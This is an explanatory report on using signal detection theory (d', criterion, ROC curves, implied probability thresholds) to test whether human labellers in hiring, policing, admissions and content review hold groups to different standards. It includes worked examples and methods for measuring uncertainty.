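# Signal detection theory as a test for bias in human labels when the truth is known

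## Human labels, ground truth and two kinds of error

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals, such as a blip on a radar screen or a tone in noise. It separately measures how well a person can distinguish cases where the right answer is yes from cases where it is no, and how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. A simple count of mistakes mixes the two. The theory can therefore help test for bias when people such as recruiters, police officers, admissions readers and content reviewers make yes-or-no judgements about others. If researchers know the right answer for each case, they can estimate how much evidence each person required. If a recruiter required more evidence to say yes to women than to men, that is evidence of bias.

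A label is the recorded result of such a judgement, for example hire or reject, search or let go, admit or refuse, violating or benign. The labeller is the person who makes the judgement, whatever their job title.

### What labels do

A label usually affects someone immediately, as when an applicant gets an interview or a post is removed. It can also become training data for a machine-learning system. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, describes both uses in content review. Reviewers decide whether a post breaks a rule against bullying. Their decisions lead to the removal of posts, and also train a model that removes the most obvious cases automatically and sends others to the reviewers. Such a model learns to reproduce its training labels, including any bias in them.

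Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, estimated how much of the bias in labels a model reproduces. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with an admissions score between 4 and 20, and treated those scores as correct. They then biased the scores by adding points to the men's and subtracting the same number, on average, from the women's. They trained models on the biased scores without a gender field, but leaving it out made little difference because the models' inputs included numerical summaries of essays, letters and résumés that identified an applicant's gender almost perfectly. The researchers also prepared a male and a female version of each application. They estimated that the gap in predicted scores between the two versions widened by about nine tenths of the gap they had added to the labels.

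The usual real-world example is Amazon's résumé-rating tool. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Amazon built it between 2014 and 2017 to rate résumés for technical jobs from one to five, and trained it on ten years of its own hiring. The tool marked down résumés containing terms like "women's". Isley and colleagues point out that a model can learn the same penalty from perfectly fair labels if it lacks some job-relevant fact that correlates with gender, because it then uses gender as a stand-in for that fact. Most people's conclusion, that the tool had picked up the prejudices of past recruiters, therefore does not follow. Something like this may have happened in Isley and colleagues' own data. With the unspoiled scores, their model favoured women slightly (by 0.64 ± 0.56 points), while models with fuller information showed almost no tilt. A biased model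 is therefore rather weak evidence about the people who labelled its training data, and learning about them requires testing the labels themselves.

Some labels do look suspect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes 2019 research in which tweets in African-American English were labelled "toxic" far more often than standard-English tweets with the same meaning. Models trained on those labels then moderated Black users more heavily. In policing, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that arrests tend to concentrate in poorer neighbourhoods, which skews crime data against Black Americans. If a police force uses a model trained on past arrests to direct its patrols, those patrols can lead to the arrests that the force uses to train the model next.

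### Four outcomes and two rates

Testing labels requires ground truth, the correct answer for each case, fixed independently of the labeller being tested. Comparing each label with the true answer gives four possible outcomes. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) works through an invented example with 1,200 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. The same arithmetic would apply to 1,200 job applicants, 200 of whom could do the job.

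| | Label: yes | Label: no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly positive | 140 hits | 60 misses | 200 |
| Truly negative | 100 false alarms | 900 correct rejections | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of truly positive cases that the labeller calls positive, here 140 out of 200, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly negative cases that the labeller calls positive, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 200 out of 1,200, or 17%. The miss and correct-rejection rates follow from the first two, since a labeller who catches 70% of the positives must miss 30%. The hit and false-alarm rates have different denominators. Because there are five times as many negatives as positives, this labeller makes more false alarms (100) than misses (60), even though they mislabel a smaller share of the negatives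 (10%) than of the positives (30%).

Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error, and medical writers call the hit rate "sensitivity". In signal detection theory, and in this report, "sensitivity" instead means the labeller's general ability to tell positive cases from negative ones.

Labellers make both kinds of error because their evidence is ambiguous. In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of an observer on a foggy street at night who hears a sound like footsteps and sees a vague outline. According to the theory, the observer's brain combines these into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. The evidence tends to be stronger when someone is there, but it varies, and an empty street sometimes produces stronger evidence than an occupied one. The observer says that someone is there when the evidence passes some threshold.

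Changing the threshold moves the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the same direction. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with mammograms. Suppose a radiologist says yes whenever the chance of cancer is above 5%, catching 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flagging 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those figures to 95 and 50. The radiologist still reads the images just as well as before, but is more willing to say yes.

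Whether a willingness to say "yes" helps or harms the person being judged depends on the setting. In hiring and admissions, "yes" helps, so a low threshold favours the applicant, and a miss means that a capable applicant is turned away. In policing and content review, "yes" does harm, so a low threshold is harsher, and the error that wrongs the person is a false alarm, as when an officer searches a driver who was carrying nothing or a reviewer removes a harmless post. A recruiter with a lower threshold for white applicants and an officer with a lower threshold for Black drivers therefore both put Black people at a disadvantage. The mathematics is the same in both cases and doesn't show who is disadvantaged, so anyone who reports a "lower threshold" for a group has to say what "yes" does to its members.

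### What accuracy, selection rates and agreement leave out

A labeller can have high accuracy, the share of cases labelled correctly, without using the evidence at all. Metz gave the example of a disease that 5% of patients have, where a doctor who always says no is right 95% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't show which errors a labeller makes. In the table above, 1,040 of the 1,200 labels are correct, or 87%. Metz compared this with another test on the same patients, which finds only 80 of the 200 sick but raises just 40 false alarms, and so is also 87% accurate. A recruiter whose decisions followed the table's pattern for men and the other test's pattern for women would be equally accurate about both, but would turn away 30% of the capable men and 60% of the capable women.

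A difference in accuracy is no better as a sign of bias. Suppose a labeller has a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate in two groups with prevalences of 17% and 60%. Accuracy is 87% in the low-prevalence group and 78% in the other, only because the labeller is worse with positive cases and the second group has more of them.

Real judgements show the problem too. Dressel and Farid asked people online to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and compared them with COMPAS, a commercial program for the same task. As Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reported, the people were right 63% of the time and the program 65%, which is no significant difference. Neither figure reveals that both had a false-alarm rate of close to 40% for Black defendants, higher than for white ones. (Whether people also demanded less evidence against Black defendants is a further question,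 since a difference in prevalence can produce such a gap as well.)

Raw selection rates have a similar defect. The labeller with identical error rates for everyone says yes to 20% of the low-prevalence group and 46% of the other. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to study medicine in the United Kingdom in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get in, partly because they had weaker qualifications and applied later. After adjustment for education and some other predictors, they were still 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, and having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. The study concluded that this implied direct discrimination, which the surname result makes hard to avoid. That conclusion depends on the adjustment and the surname result, because qualifications alone could have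 produced the raw gap. Even adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

Another common check is to give the same cases to two labellers and count how often they agree. This catches carelessness and vague instructions, but not a bias that both labellers share. If two admissions readers both hold applicants with foreign-sounding names to a higher standard, they will reject the same people and agree often.

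Consistent decisions can still be biased. A member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a computer program to screen applicants for interview, partly to save work and partly, according to a 1988 editorial in the AI Incident Database, to remove inconsistencies in how the admissions staff did the job. In December 1986 two senior lecturers told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European names. The commission investigated, and Hansard's *St Georges Medical School* (1988) records a minister's statement that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The program would still have passed a test of consistency, because a program of this kind treats like applications alike every time.

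### Where the truth comes from

Everything therefore rests on having an answer that does not come from the labellers. Researchers have got one in three ways.

When an experimenter builds the cases, nobody can dispute the right answers. In laboratory studies of the decision to shoot, a person appears on a screen holding either a gun or a harmless object, and the experimenter varies the person's race from trial to trial. In one of the datasets used in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, 56 white participants from the University of Chicago's undergraduate subject pools each went through 100 such trials. However, students at a screen may not behave like police officers in a street.

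An expert can supply the true label. Bakalar and colleagues had a specialist in the written policy judge a subset of the posts that ordinary reviewers had labelled, and treated the specialist's judgments as correct. This suits questions where a rule determines the right answer, although the expert can misapply the rule or share the reviewers' bias.

Another source of truth is a later outcome, such as a biopsy that shows whether a radiologist was right. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a follow-up to Dressel and Farid's experiment, had people estimate the chance that a defendant would be rearrested within two years of release, which researchers can check against court and police records. Outcomes record real events, but they can be flawed measures, as rearrest is because it depends on policing as well as on offending. They are also often missing for exactly the people one wants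 to know about. For example, an employer finds out how well someone does the job only after hiring that person.

### A short history

The idea of using errors of judgement to measure things goes back to Gustav Fechner's *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860). Someone who compares a weight of 18 grams with one of 20 will sometimes call the lighter one heavier. Fechner treated this as measurement error. Each lift produces a sensation that varies around an average, following the normal curve that Gauss had applied to errors in physical measurement. The more often people confuse two weights, the closer together the average sensations must be. How often people make mistakes can therefore be converted into the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, even though nobody can observe the sensations. In 1927 Louis Thurstone extended the approach to qualities with no physical scale, such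 as how much people prefer one brand to another. The merit of a job application is arguably another such quality.

Fechner's methods did not deal well with people who say yes too readily, such as an observer who claims to hear a tone on every trial and so never misses one. The methods measured sensitivity by hits, and later corrections for false alarms were only approximate (Acoustics Today, 2021).

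A better treatment came out of military engineering. Radar and sonar operators had to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen was an aircraft or nothing. After the Second World War, according to Acoustics Today (2015), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how people make such decisions. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector, and Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied it to the human senses. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) analysed observers looking for light signals against a uniformly lit background. It modelled the observer as a decision-maker whose answers depend on what the eye picks up, on expectations and on the consequences of each kind of error. John Swets and David Green then applied the theory to hearing research, and their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*,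 became the standard text.

The Association for Psychological Science's award citation, *John Swets*, names Swets as the intellectual father of signal detection theory, while *Rediscovering the Past* credits Fechner and describes response bias as a later embellishment. That may be fair for measuring weights and tones, but response bias is the important part for a test of bias, because it lets one estimate the labeller's threshold.

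Radiologists took up the theory in the 1960s for the kind of problem that Metz describes. By 2000, Swets and colleagues were recommending it for many yes-or-no questions, including whether a patient will commit violence, whether someone is lying and whether an applicant will succeed. Other researchers used it to study child welfare decisions and police searches. In 2021, Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook proposed applying it to the labels used in machine-learning systems. They had noticed that researchers who study algorithmic fairness often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. They proposed comparing reviewers' labels with the expert's rulings to infer the threshold that the reviewers had applied to each group of users.

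## How signal detection theory separates sensitivity from criterion

Inferring a threshold from someone's labels requires a model of how the labels arise. The standard one, the equal-variance model, builds on the varying evidence and the threshold described in the previous section. It assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) among truly negative cases, and another with the same spread but a higher mean among truly positive cases. It also assumes that the labeller applies the same threshold to every case.

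Evidence has no natural unit, so the usual convention puts the mean of the negative cases at 0 and uses the standard deviation of either distribution as the unit. The mean of the positive cases then lies at d', the labeller's sensitivity, and the threshold lies at t. To the right of t, the area under the negative curve is the false-alarm rate and the area under the positive curve is the hit rate. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example with a d' of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, where the false-alarm rate is about 31% and the hit rate is about 93%. Moving the threshold shifts both rates in the same direction, so a labeller can raise the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate only if the two curves overlap less.

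### From error rates to d', t and c

Researchers work backwards from the two rates to t and d' using the function z. On a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point with a share p of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(.16) is about -1. In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV.

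Write H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate. A share F of the negative cases lies above the threshold, so a share 1 - F lies below it, which gives the threshold directly:

t = z(1 - F) = -z(F)

The positive curve is the same curve shifted to the right by d', so the threshold lies at t - d' relative to its mean. A share 1 - H of the positive cases lies below the threshold, so t - d' = z(1 - H) = -z(H). Rearranging gives the sensitivity:

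d' = z(H) + t = z(H) - z(F)

The criterion c is the same threshold measured from the midpoint between the two means, d'/2, where the curves cross:

c = t - d'/2 = -(z(H) + z(F))/2

A positive c means the labeller is reluctant to say yes, and a negative c means the labeller says yes readily. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. The best threshold depends on prevalence and on how serious each kind of error is, so it isn't necessarily at a c of 0. Older studies often report β instead, which is the height of the positive curve at the threshold divided by the height of the negative curve there. The natural logarithm of β equals c times d', so β can change when only sensitivity has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov give this as one reason why many researchers now prefer c.

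These formulas can separate the errors of the recruiter in the previous section, who was 87% accurate about both men and women.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | t | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 70% | 10% | 1.28 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Women | 40% | 4% | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The recruiter requires more evidence from women than from men, and also seems somewhat worse at telling which women are capable. The gap between the groups is 0.47 in t and 0.62 in c. These gaps differ because c is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, which moves when d' changes. They would be equal if d' were the same for both groups.

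### Two people with equally good memories

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of memory. In one test, two people study 50 faces, then see them mixed with 50 new ones and say which they have seen before. The first recognises 42 of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 8 of the new ones, for a hit rate of .84 and a false-alarm rate of .16. The second recognises 49 old faces but also claims to recognise 25 new ones, for rates of .98 and .50. The first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so by accuracy alone the first seems to have the better memory.

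For the first person, z(.84) is 0.99 and z(.16) is -0.99, so d' is 1.99 and c is 0. For the second, z(.98) is 2.05 and z(.50) is 0, so d' is 2.05 and c is -1.03. Both people's memories separate old faces from new ones by about two standard deviations, but the second person is much more willing to say yes. Because half the faces are new, that willingness adds more false alarms than hits.

### The ROC curve

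If a labeller's sensitivity stays fixed while the threshold goes from very strict to very lenient, the labeller's position on a graph of hit rate against false-alarm rate moves from the bottom left corner (never saying yes) to the top right (always saying yes). This path is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. In the equal-variance model it follows z(H) = z(F) + d', so each value of d' has its own curve and each point on a curve corresponds to a different threshold. The two people in the memory test are at different points on almost the same curve. The radiologist in the previous section also stays on almost the same curve after relaxing the threshold. Hit and false-alarm rates of 80% and 20% give a d' of 1.68, and rates of 95% and 50% give 1.64.

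A labeller who cannot tell the cases apart has a d' of 0 and moves along the diagonal, where the two rates are always equal. Better labellers have curves that bow towards the top left corner, so the area under the curve measures sensitivity, from .5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

The area also has a concrete meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case produces stronger evidence than a randomly chosen negative one. In the equal-variance model, the difference between the two amounts of evidence is normal with mean d' and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The chance that this difference is above zero is therefore

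area = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ, the reverse of z, gives the share of the standard normal curve to the left of a point. A d' of 2 corresponds to an area of .92. Someone with that sensitivity who saw one old and one new face side by side would pick the old one 92% of the time, and no threshold would come into it.

A set of yes-or-no labels supplies only one point on the curve, and the rest has to be inferred from the model's assumptions. Graded judgements supply more points. If admissions readers score applicants from 1 to 6, a researcher can count only a 6 as a yes, then a 5 or 6, and so on down the scale, which gives five points. The researcher can then test whether the two distributions have the same spread, which is impossible with a single pair of rates. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* (2006) compared several ways of analysing judgements with confidence ratings and found area-based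 measures the most consistent.

### Why percent correct and A' are not free of assumptions

Percent correct depends on an assumption about how evidence is distributed, though researchers who distrust bell curves sometimes use it because they think it assumes nothing. Using it to measure ability assumes that it stays the same when only the threshold moves. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate must then rise by the same amount. Under that assumption, the first person in the memory test, who has a hit rate of .84 and a false-alarm rate of .16, could relax the threshold until the false-alarm rate was .32 and recognise every old face. This would be true if evidence were spread evenly over a fixed range, with no tails, which seems a stranger assumption than the normal curve.

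Prevalence can also distort comparisons of accuracy between labellers. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes a fingerprint-matching task in which experts said "different" more often than "same", and novices did the reverse. Changing the proportion of matching pairs would therefore change the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

A more sophisticated alternative is A', which Pollack and Norman devised in 1964 as an estimate of the area under the ROC curve from one pair of rates. When the hit rate is at least as high as the false-alarm rate, the formula is

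A' = .5 + (H - F)(1 + H - F) / (4H(1 - F))

A' depends on an assumption about the distribution of evidence, although many researchers describe it as "nonparametric", meaning that it doesn't depend on a particular distribution. The assumption is harder to see because the formula contains no z. Each value of A' implies its own ROC curve, and the curve through the first person's rates in the memory test reaches a hit rate of 100% at a false-alarm rate of 38%. Once the threshold is low enough to produce that false-alarm rate, no truly positive case would have evidence below it. Because A' implies these curves, it gives the first person .90 and the second .86, although the equal-variance areas are .92 and .93.

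Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Stanislaw and Todorov cite Macmillan and Creelman's argument against using A', and also Donaldson's suggestion that A' may beat d' when the distributions are normal but differ in spread. The case against A' is fairly strong for a test of bias, because the test has to separate sensitivity from the threshold and A' changes with the threshold.

### Estimates from real counts

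The formulas break down when a labeller catches every positive case or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens often with small samples. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, ran into it when designing tests of how well people catch errors in AI-written drafts, since each draft holds only a few errors. They recommend the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each of the four cells of the table:

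corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (truly positive cases + 1)

Researchers correct the false-alarm rate in the same way. They apply the correction to all their data, whether or not a rate is extreme. The main alternative changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 - 1/(2N) respectively, where N is the number of cases used to calculate the rate.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two corrections by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of sensitivity, threshold and number of trials. The log-linear correction usually gave less biased estimates of d', and it always underestimated d', while the other correction could overestimate or underestimate it. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the other correction gave an average d' of 0.56. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in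 *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, still preferred it, repeating an objection that Hautus had simulated unrealistically lenient observers. However, Hautus also simulated observers with a c of 0, and the log-linear correction did better for them too.

Neither correction makes it safe to compare small groups with large ones. Suppose an officer correctly identifies all 10 guilty drivers in one group and all 200 in another, with the same false-alarm rate in both. The log-linear correction changes the two perfect hit rates to .955 and .998, and c comes out 0.56 higher for the smaller group. The correction alone produces this difference, which could be mistaken for the officer demanding more evidence against members of the smaller group.

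Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, found the same kind of problem with sensitivity. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which everyone had the same d', but half the participants judged 20 cases of each kind and the other half 80. On a standard test, d' was significantly higher in the group with fewer cases 8.8% of the time, instead of the expected 2.5%. Minority groups usually supply fewer cases, so this error would tend to affect the comparison that matters most. Miller concluded that when d' is below 3, the choice of correction probably matters little with 50 to 100 cases of each kind.

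### How uncertain a group difference is

Enough cases to avoid bias may still be too few for a precise answer. The usual approximation for the sampling variance of z(H) is

variance of z(H) ≈ H(1 - H) / (N × φ²)

where N is the number of truly positive cases and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z(H). The top line and N give the ordinary variance of a proportion, and φ² converts it to the z scale. The same formula gives the variance of z(F) from the truly negative cases. The variance of d' is the sum of the two, and since c is half of a sum, its variance is a quarter of that.

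A recruiter might have a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate for both men and women. Each group has 50 capable applicants and 250 others. The variance of z(H) is 0.035 and that of z(F) is 0.012, so the criterion c has a variance of 0.047/4, or about 0.012, and a standard error of 0.11. The difference in c between the groups has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.15, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.30.

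That margin is so wide that a study with 50 capable applicants in each group could easily miss a difference of 0.30 in c. If c were that much higher for women, with the same sensitivity, the recruiter would accept 59% of capable women and 70% of capable men. Adding incapable applicants would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only narrow the margin to ±0.26. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.30, a study would need about 100 capable applicants in each group, with five incapable applicants for each capable one. Detecting a difference of 0.20 would require about 230 capable applicants in each group, and a difference of 0.10 about 900.

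The approximation can fail when rates are close to 0 or 1. Suero and colleagues simulated 72 conditions with between 20 and 80 cases of each kind, and found that the approximation sometimes greatly overestimated the variance. They recommend Miller's method, which lists every possible number of hits and false alarms, converts each to a z, and weights it by its probability.

### The same model as a regression

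A regression can estimate all these quantities at once, with their standard errors. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a convenient version of the model for a memory task. It puts zero at the midpoint, so that the means lie at d'/2 and -d'/2, and the chance of a yes is Φ(d'/2 - c) for an old item and Φ(-d'/2 - c) for a new one. If x is +1/2 for a truly positive case and -1/2 for a truly negative one, a single equation covers both:

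z(probability of yes) = -c + d'x

This is a probit regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no result on the z scale. To compare two groups, let g be 0 for men and 1 for women, and add two terms:

z(probability of yes) = b0 + b1x + b2g + b3gx

For men, c is -b0 and d' is b1. The coefficient b2 is the difference in criterion with its sign reversed, so a negative b2 means the labeller demands more evidence from women. The coefficient b3 is the difference in sensitivity.

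For the recruiter in the table above, b2 is -0.62 and b3 is -0.31. With 200 capable and 1,000 other applicants in each group, the margins of error are about ±0.15 and ±0.31. The recruiter clearly has a higher criterion for women, but the apparent difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. If x were coded 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones, b2 would measure the difference in t instead, and would be -0.47.

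### Why labellers and cases need their own terms

Most sets of labels come from many labellers. Stanislaw and Todorov advise adding up their hits and false alarms only when the labellers have similar sensitivity and similar thresholds. Suppose two recruiters both have a d' of 2, but one has a c of 1 and the other a c of -1. Their average hit rate is 74% and their average false-alarm rate 26%, which gives a d' of only 1.28.

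Pooling labels can also create a group difference when no recruiter treats the groups differently. Take two recruiters with a d' of 2, one strict (c = 0.5) and one lenient (c = -0.5), who each treat men and women alike. If the strict recruiter handles 80% of the women and 20% of the men, and the lenient one handles the rest, the pooled labels give a c of 0.28 for women and -0.28 for men. The women are at a disadvantage because of how the firm assigns applications, so retraining either recruiter to be fairer would not fix it.

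A multilevel regression avoids this by giving each labeller a separate threshold. It treats these thresholds as random effects, meaning draws from a normal distribution whose spread it estimates from the data. A labeller with few cases then gets an estimate close to the average, so a perfect record on ten cases no longer needs a special correction. The gap between groups can vary by labeller in the same way, which shows whether a bias is general or comes from a few people.

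Cases need random effects too. If 20 recruiters read the same 50 files from capable women, they produce 1,000 labels but still judge only 50 women. If a few of those files look weak on paper, all 20 recruiters will tend to reject them, and an analysis that treats the labels as independent will overstate the evidence for a higher threshold. Adding more recruiters would not make up for having so few files. Peh and colleagues describe a similar problem in tests of people's work, where a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get.

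*Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argued for multilevel models over separate calculations for each person, and supplied free software for fitting them. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* used both approaches to study family doctors' decisions about whether to refer patients urgently. Each doctor judged 24 written cases that called for a referral and 24 that did not. The separate calculations needed the half-case correction because some doctors had no hits or no false alarms. The multilevel regression used the raw decisions and accounted for each doctor having made many of them. *The Impact of Speed and Bias on the Cognitive Processes of Experts* (2017) used a Bayesian multilevel method to fit the equal-variance model to pathologists' and novices' decisions about medical images.

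Such results are hard to compare because random effects change the unit of measurement. Once the model accounts separately for differences between cases and between labellers, less unexplained variation remains, and d' and c are in units of that smaller variation. The same labels can therefore give a larger d' in a multilevel model than in the simple formula.

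## Measuring bias between groups of people being judged

A gap of 0.47 in the threshold t between men and women is hard to interpret, because t is in units of evidence that nobody can observe. Bakalar and colleagues convert each threshold into a probability, which is how likely a post had to be to break the rules before reviewers would call it violating. Psychologists usually test for bias by comparing criteria instead, and the two tests can find bias in opposite directions on the same labels.

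### From labels to an implied threshold

In the Facebook team's main example, reviewers decide whether posts violate a policy against bullying, and a specialist in that policy judges some of the same posts. An analyst treats the specialist's judgments as ground truth, although specialists make mistakes too. The analyst sorts the posts into groups, for example by who wrote them. Within each group, the analyst compares the reviewers' labels with the specialist's judgments to get a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, then calculates d' and t from these rates using the equal-variance model, whose assumptions may not hold for real posts.

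The next step uses the group's prevalence, p, as measured by the specialist's rulings. Consider a post whose evidence lies exactly at the threshold. Violating posts produce evidence of that strength in proportion to the height of the positive curve at t, and benign posts in proportion to the height of the negative curve. The ratio of the two heights is β from the previous section, which in the equal-variance model equals exp(td' - d'²/2). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, one multiplies the group's starting odds by this ratio:

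odds at the threshold = (p/(1 - p)) × exp(td' - d'²/2)

Expressed as a probability, this is the implied threshold:

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + ((1 - p)/p) × exp(-td' + d'²/2))

For the recruiter in the previous sections, p is 17% for both men and women. For men, t is 1.28 and d' is 1.81, which implies that the recruiter said yes when a man's chance of being capable was at least 28%. For women, t is 1.75 and d' is 1.50, which implies a higher threshold of 47%.

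### Thresholds and the cost of errors

A threshold on probability corresponds to a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. Bakalar and colleagues explain this with an invented example of a doctor deciding which patients should have chemotherapy. The doctor can sort patients by their risk of cancer but cannot tell which ones have it. The doctor considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. For 34 female patients, the harm from mistakes is as follows, counting each unnecessary treatment as 1.

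| Chance of cancer | Patients | Cost of treating them all | Cost of treating none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 17% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 25% | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The doctor does best by treating only patients in the two riskiest categories. More generally, suppose a patient has probability q of having cancer, and one false negative is as bad as k false positives. Treating the patient has an expected loss of 1 - q, and not treating has an expected loss of kq, so treatment is better when q is above 1/(1 + k), which is 20% when k is 4. By the same formula, a platform that considers filtering a genuine post ten times as bad as letting spam through has a k of 0.1 and should filter only posts that are at least 91% likely to be spam.

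The best threshold for treatment, 1/(1 + k), does not depend on prevalence. In the example, 22% of the men and 26% of the women have cancer, and more of the men are in the low-risk categories. The best policy for men is still to treat anyone whose risk of cancer is above 20%, provided that the two mistakes are as bad for men as for women.

The calculation also works in reverse. Given an implied threshold, one can find the cost ratio that would make the labeller's decisions the cheapest available:

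k = (1 - implied threshold)/implied threshold = ((1 - p)/p) × exp(-td' + d'²/2)

A doctor who treats women in the 25% category and above but men in the 17% category and above acts as if k were 3 for women and 5 for men. That may be deliberate, or the doctor may be overestimating men's risk. The cost ratio describes the labeller's decisions, and may not match what the labeller believes. The recruiter's k is 2.5 for men and 1.1 for women, so the recruiter acts as if turning away a capable man were more than twice as serious, relative to a bad hire, as turning away a capable woman.

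It follows, according to Bakalar and colleagues, that a fair system should have the same implied threshold for every group if the harm from a false positive doesn't depend on which group it affects, and neither does the harm from a false negative. A company may decide that the harms do differ between groups, but they argue that it should make that decision openly and then check that its labellers are carrying it out.

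### What Facebook has disclosed

Bakalar and colleagues describe the method but report no measured d', threshold or cost ratio for any group of users. Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021) describes software that uses the method, a toolkit launched in 2018 that can compare annotators' labels with those of experts. It separates differences in how hard each group's content is to label from differences in the thresholds that labellers apply. The inputs include sampling weights, which matter because the implied threshold depends on prevalence. If the experts mostly re-examine posts that users have complained about, the unweighted sample will contain too many violating posts and the implied threshold will be too high.

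Facebook gives no results either, and describes the toolkit as optional. Relman Colfax's earlier *Civil Rights Audit Final Report* on the company found that teams had used the toolkit only a limited number of times. It gave two examples, a camera that tracked some skin tones and genders less well and a model that flagged political content during India's 2019 elections. Neither involved testing reviewers' labels for bias. The auditors wanted such checks to be mandatory across the company. OECD's *Fairness Flow*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, repeats the company's description. An outsider could not judge from these documents whether Facebook's reviewers held different groups to different standards, or whether the method works well on real labels.

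### Equal criteria or equal implied thresholds

Psychologists usually use c to measure response bias. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), for example, uses it to measure bias in people deciding whether two photographs show the same face. The usual test for bias between groups would be whether c is the same for each.

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, argue for comparing a person's criterion with the best one for the situation. In the notation used here it is

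best c = ln((1 - p)/(pk)) / d'

When the payoffs include rewards for correct answers, k is the gain from getting a positive case right instead of wrong, divided by the corresponding gain for a negative case. The best c is higher when positive cases are rare, because most cases with middling evidence are then negative, and lower when misses do a lot of harm. Dividing by d' means that a labeller with good evidence should rely on it and adjust c only slightly, while a labeller with poor evidence should adjust c a lot.

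The formula implies that a labeller who minimises the harm from errors must use different criteria for groups with different prevalence. Suppose reviewers have a d' of 2 for each of two groups of users, and 40% of the posts they review from the first group and 10% from the second break the rules. The table compares using a c of 0 for everyone with using an implied threshold of 50%, which is right when the two kinds of error are equally bad.

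| Policy | Prevalence | c | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Implied threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same criterion | 40% | 0 | 16% | 16% | 40% |
| Same criterion | 10% | 0 | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| Same implied threshold | 40% | 0.20 | 21% | 11% | 50% |
| Same implied threshold | 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 2% | 50% |

If reviewers use the same criterion for both groups, the error rates are equal, but reviewers remove posts from the second group that have only a 10% chance of violating the rules. If they use the same implied threshold for both groups, they miss more than half of the second group's violating posts. For every 1,000 posts from the second group, the same criterion produces 143 wrongful removals and 16 misses, while the same implied threshold produces 16 wrongful removals and 54 misses. Switching from the same criterion to the same implied threshold therefore reduces total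 errors from 159 to 70 in the second group, but only from 159 to 154 in the first.

The tests can also disagree when prevalence is equal but d' differs, because the logarithm of β is c times d'. If both groups have a prevalence of 20% and a c of 0.5, the implied threshold is 40% for a group with a d' of 2 and 29% for a group with a d' of 1. Locke and Robinson recommend using the logarithm of β rather than c for comparisons of this kind.

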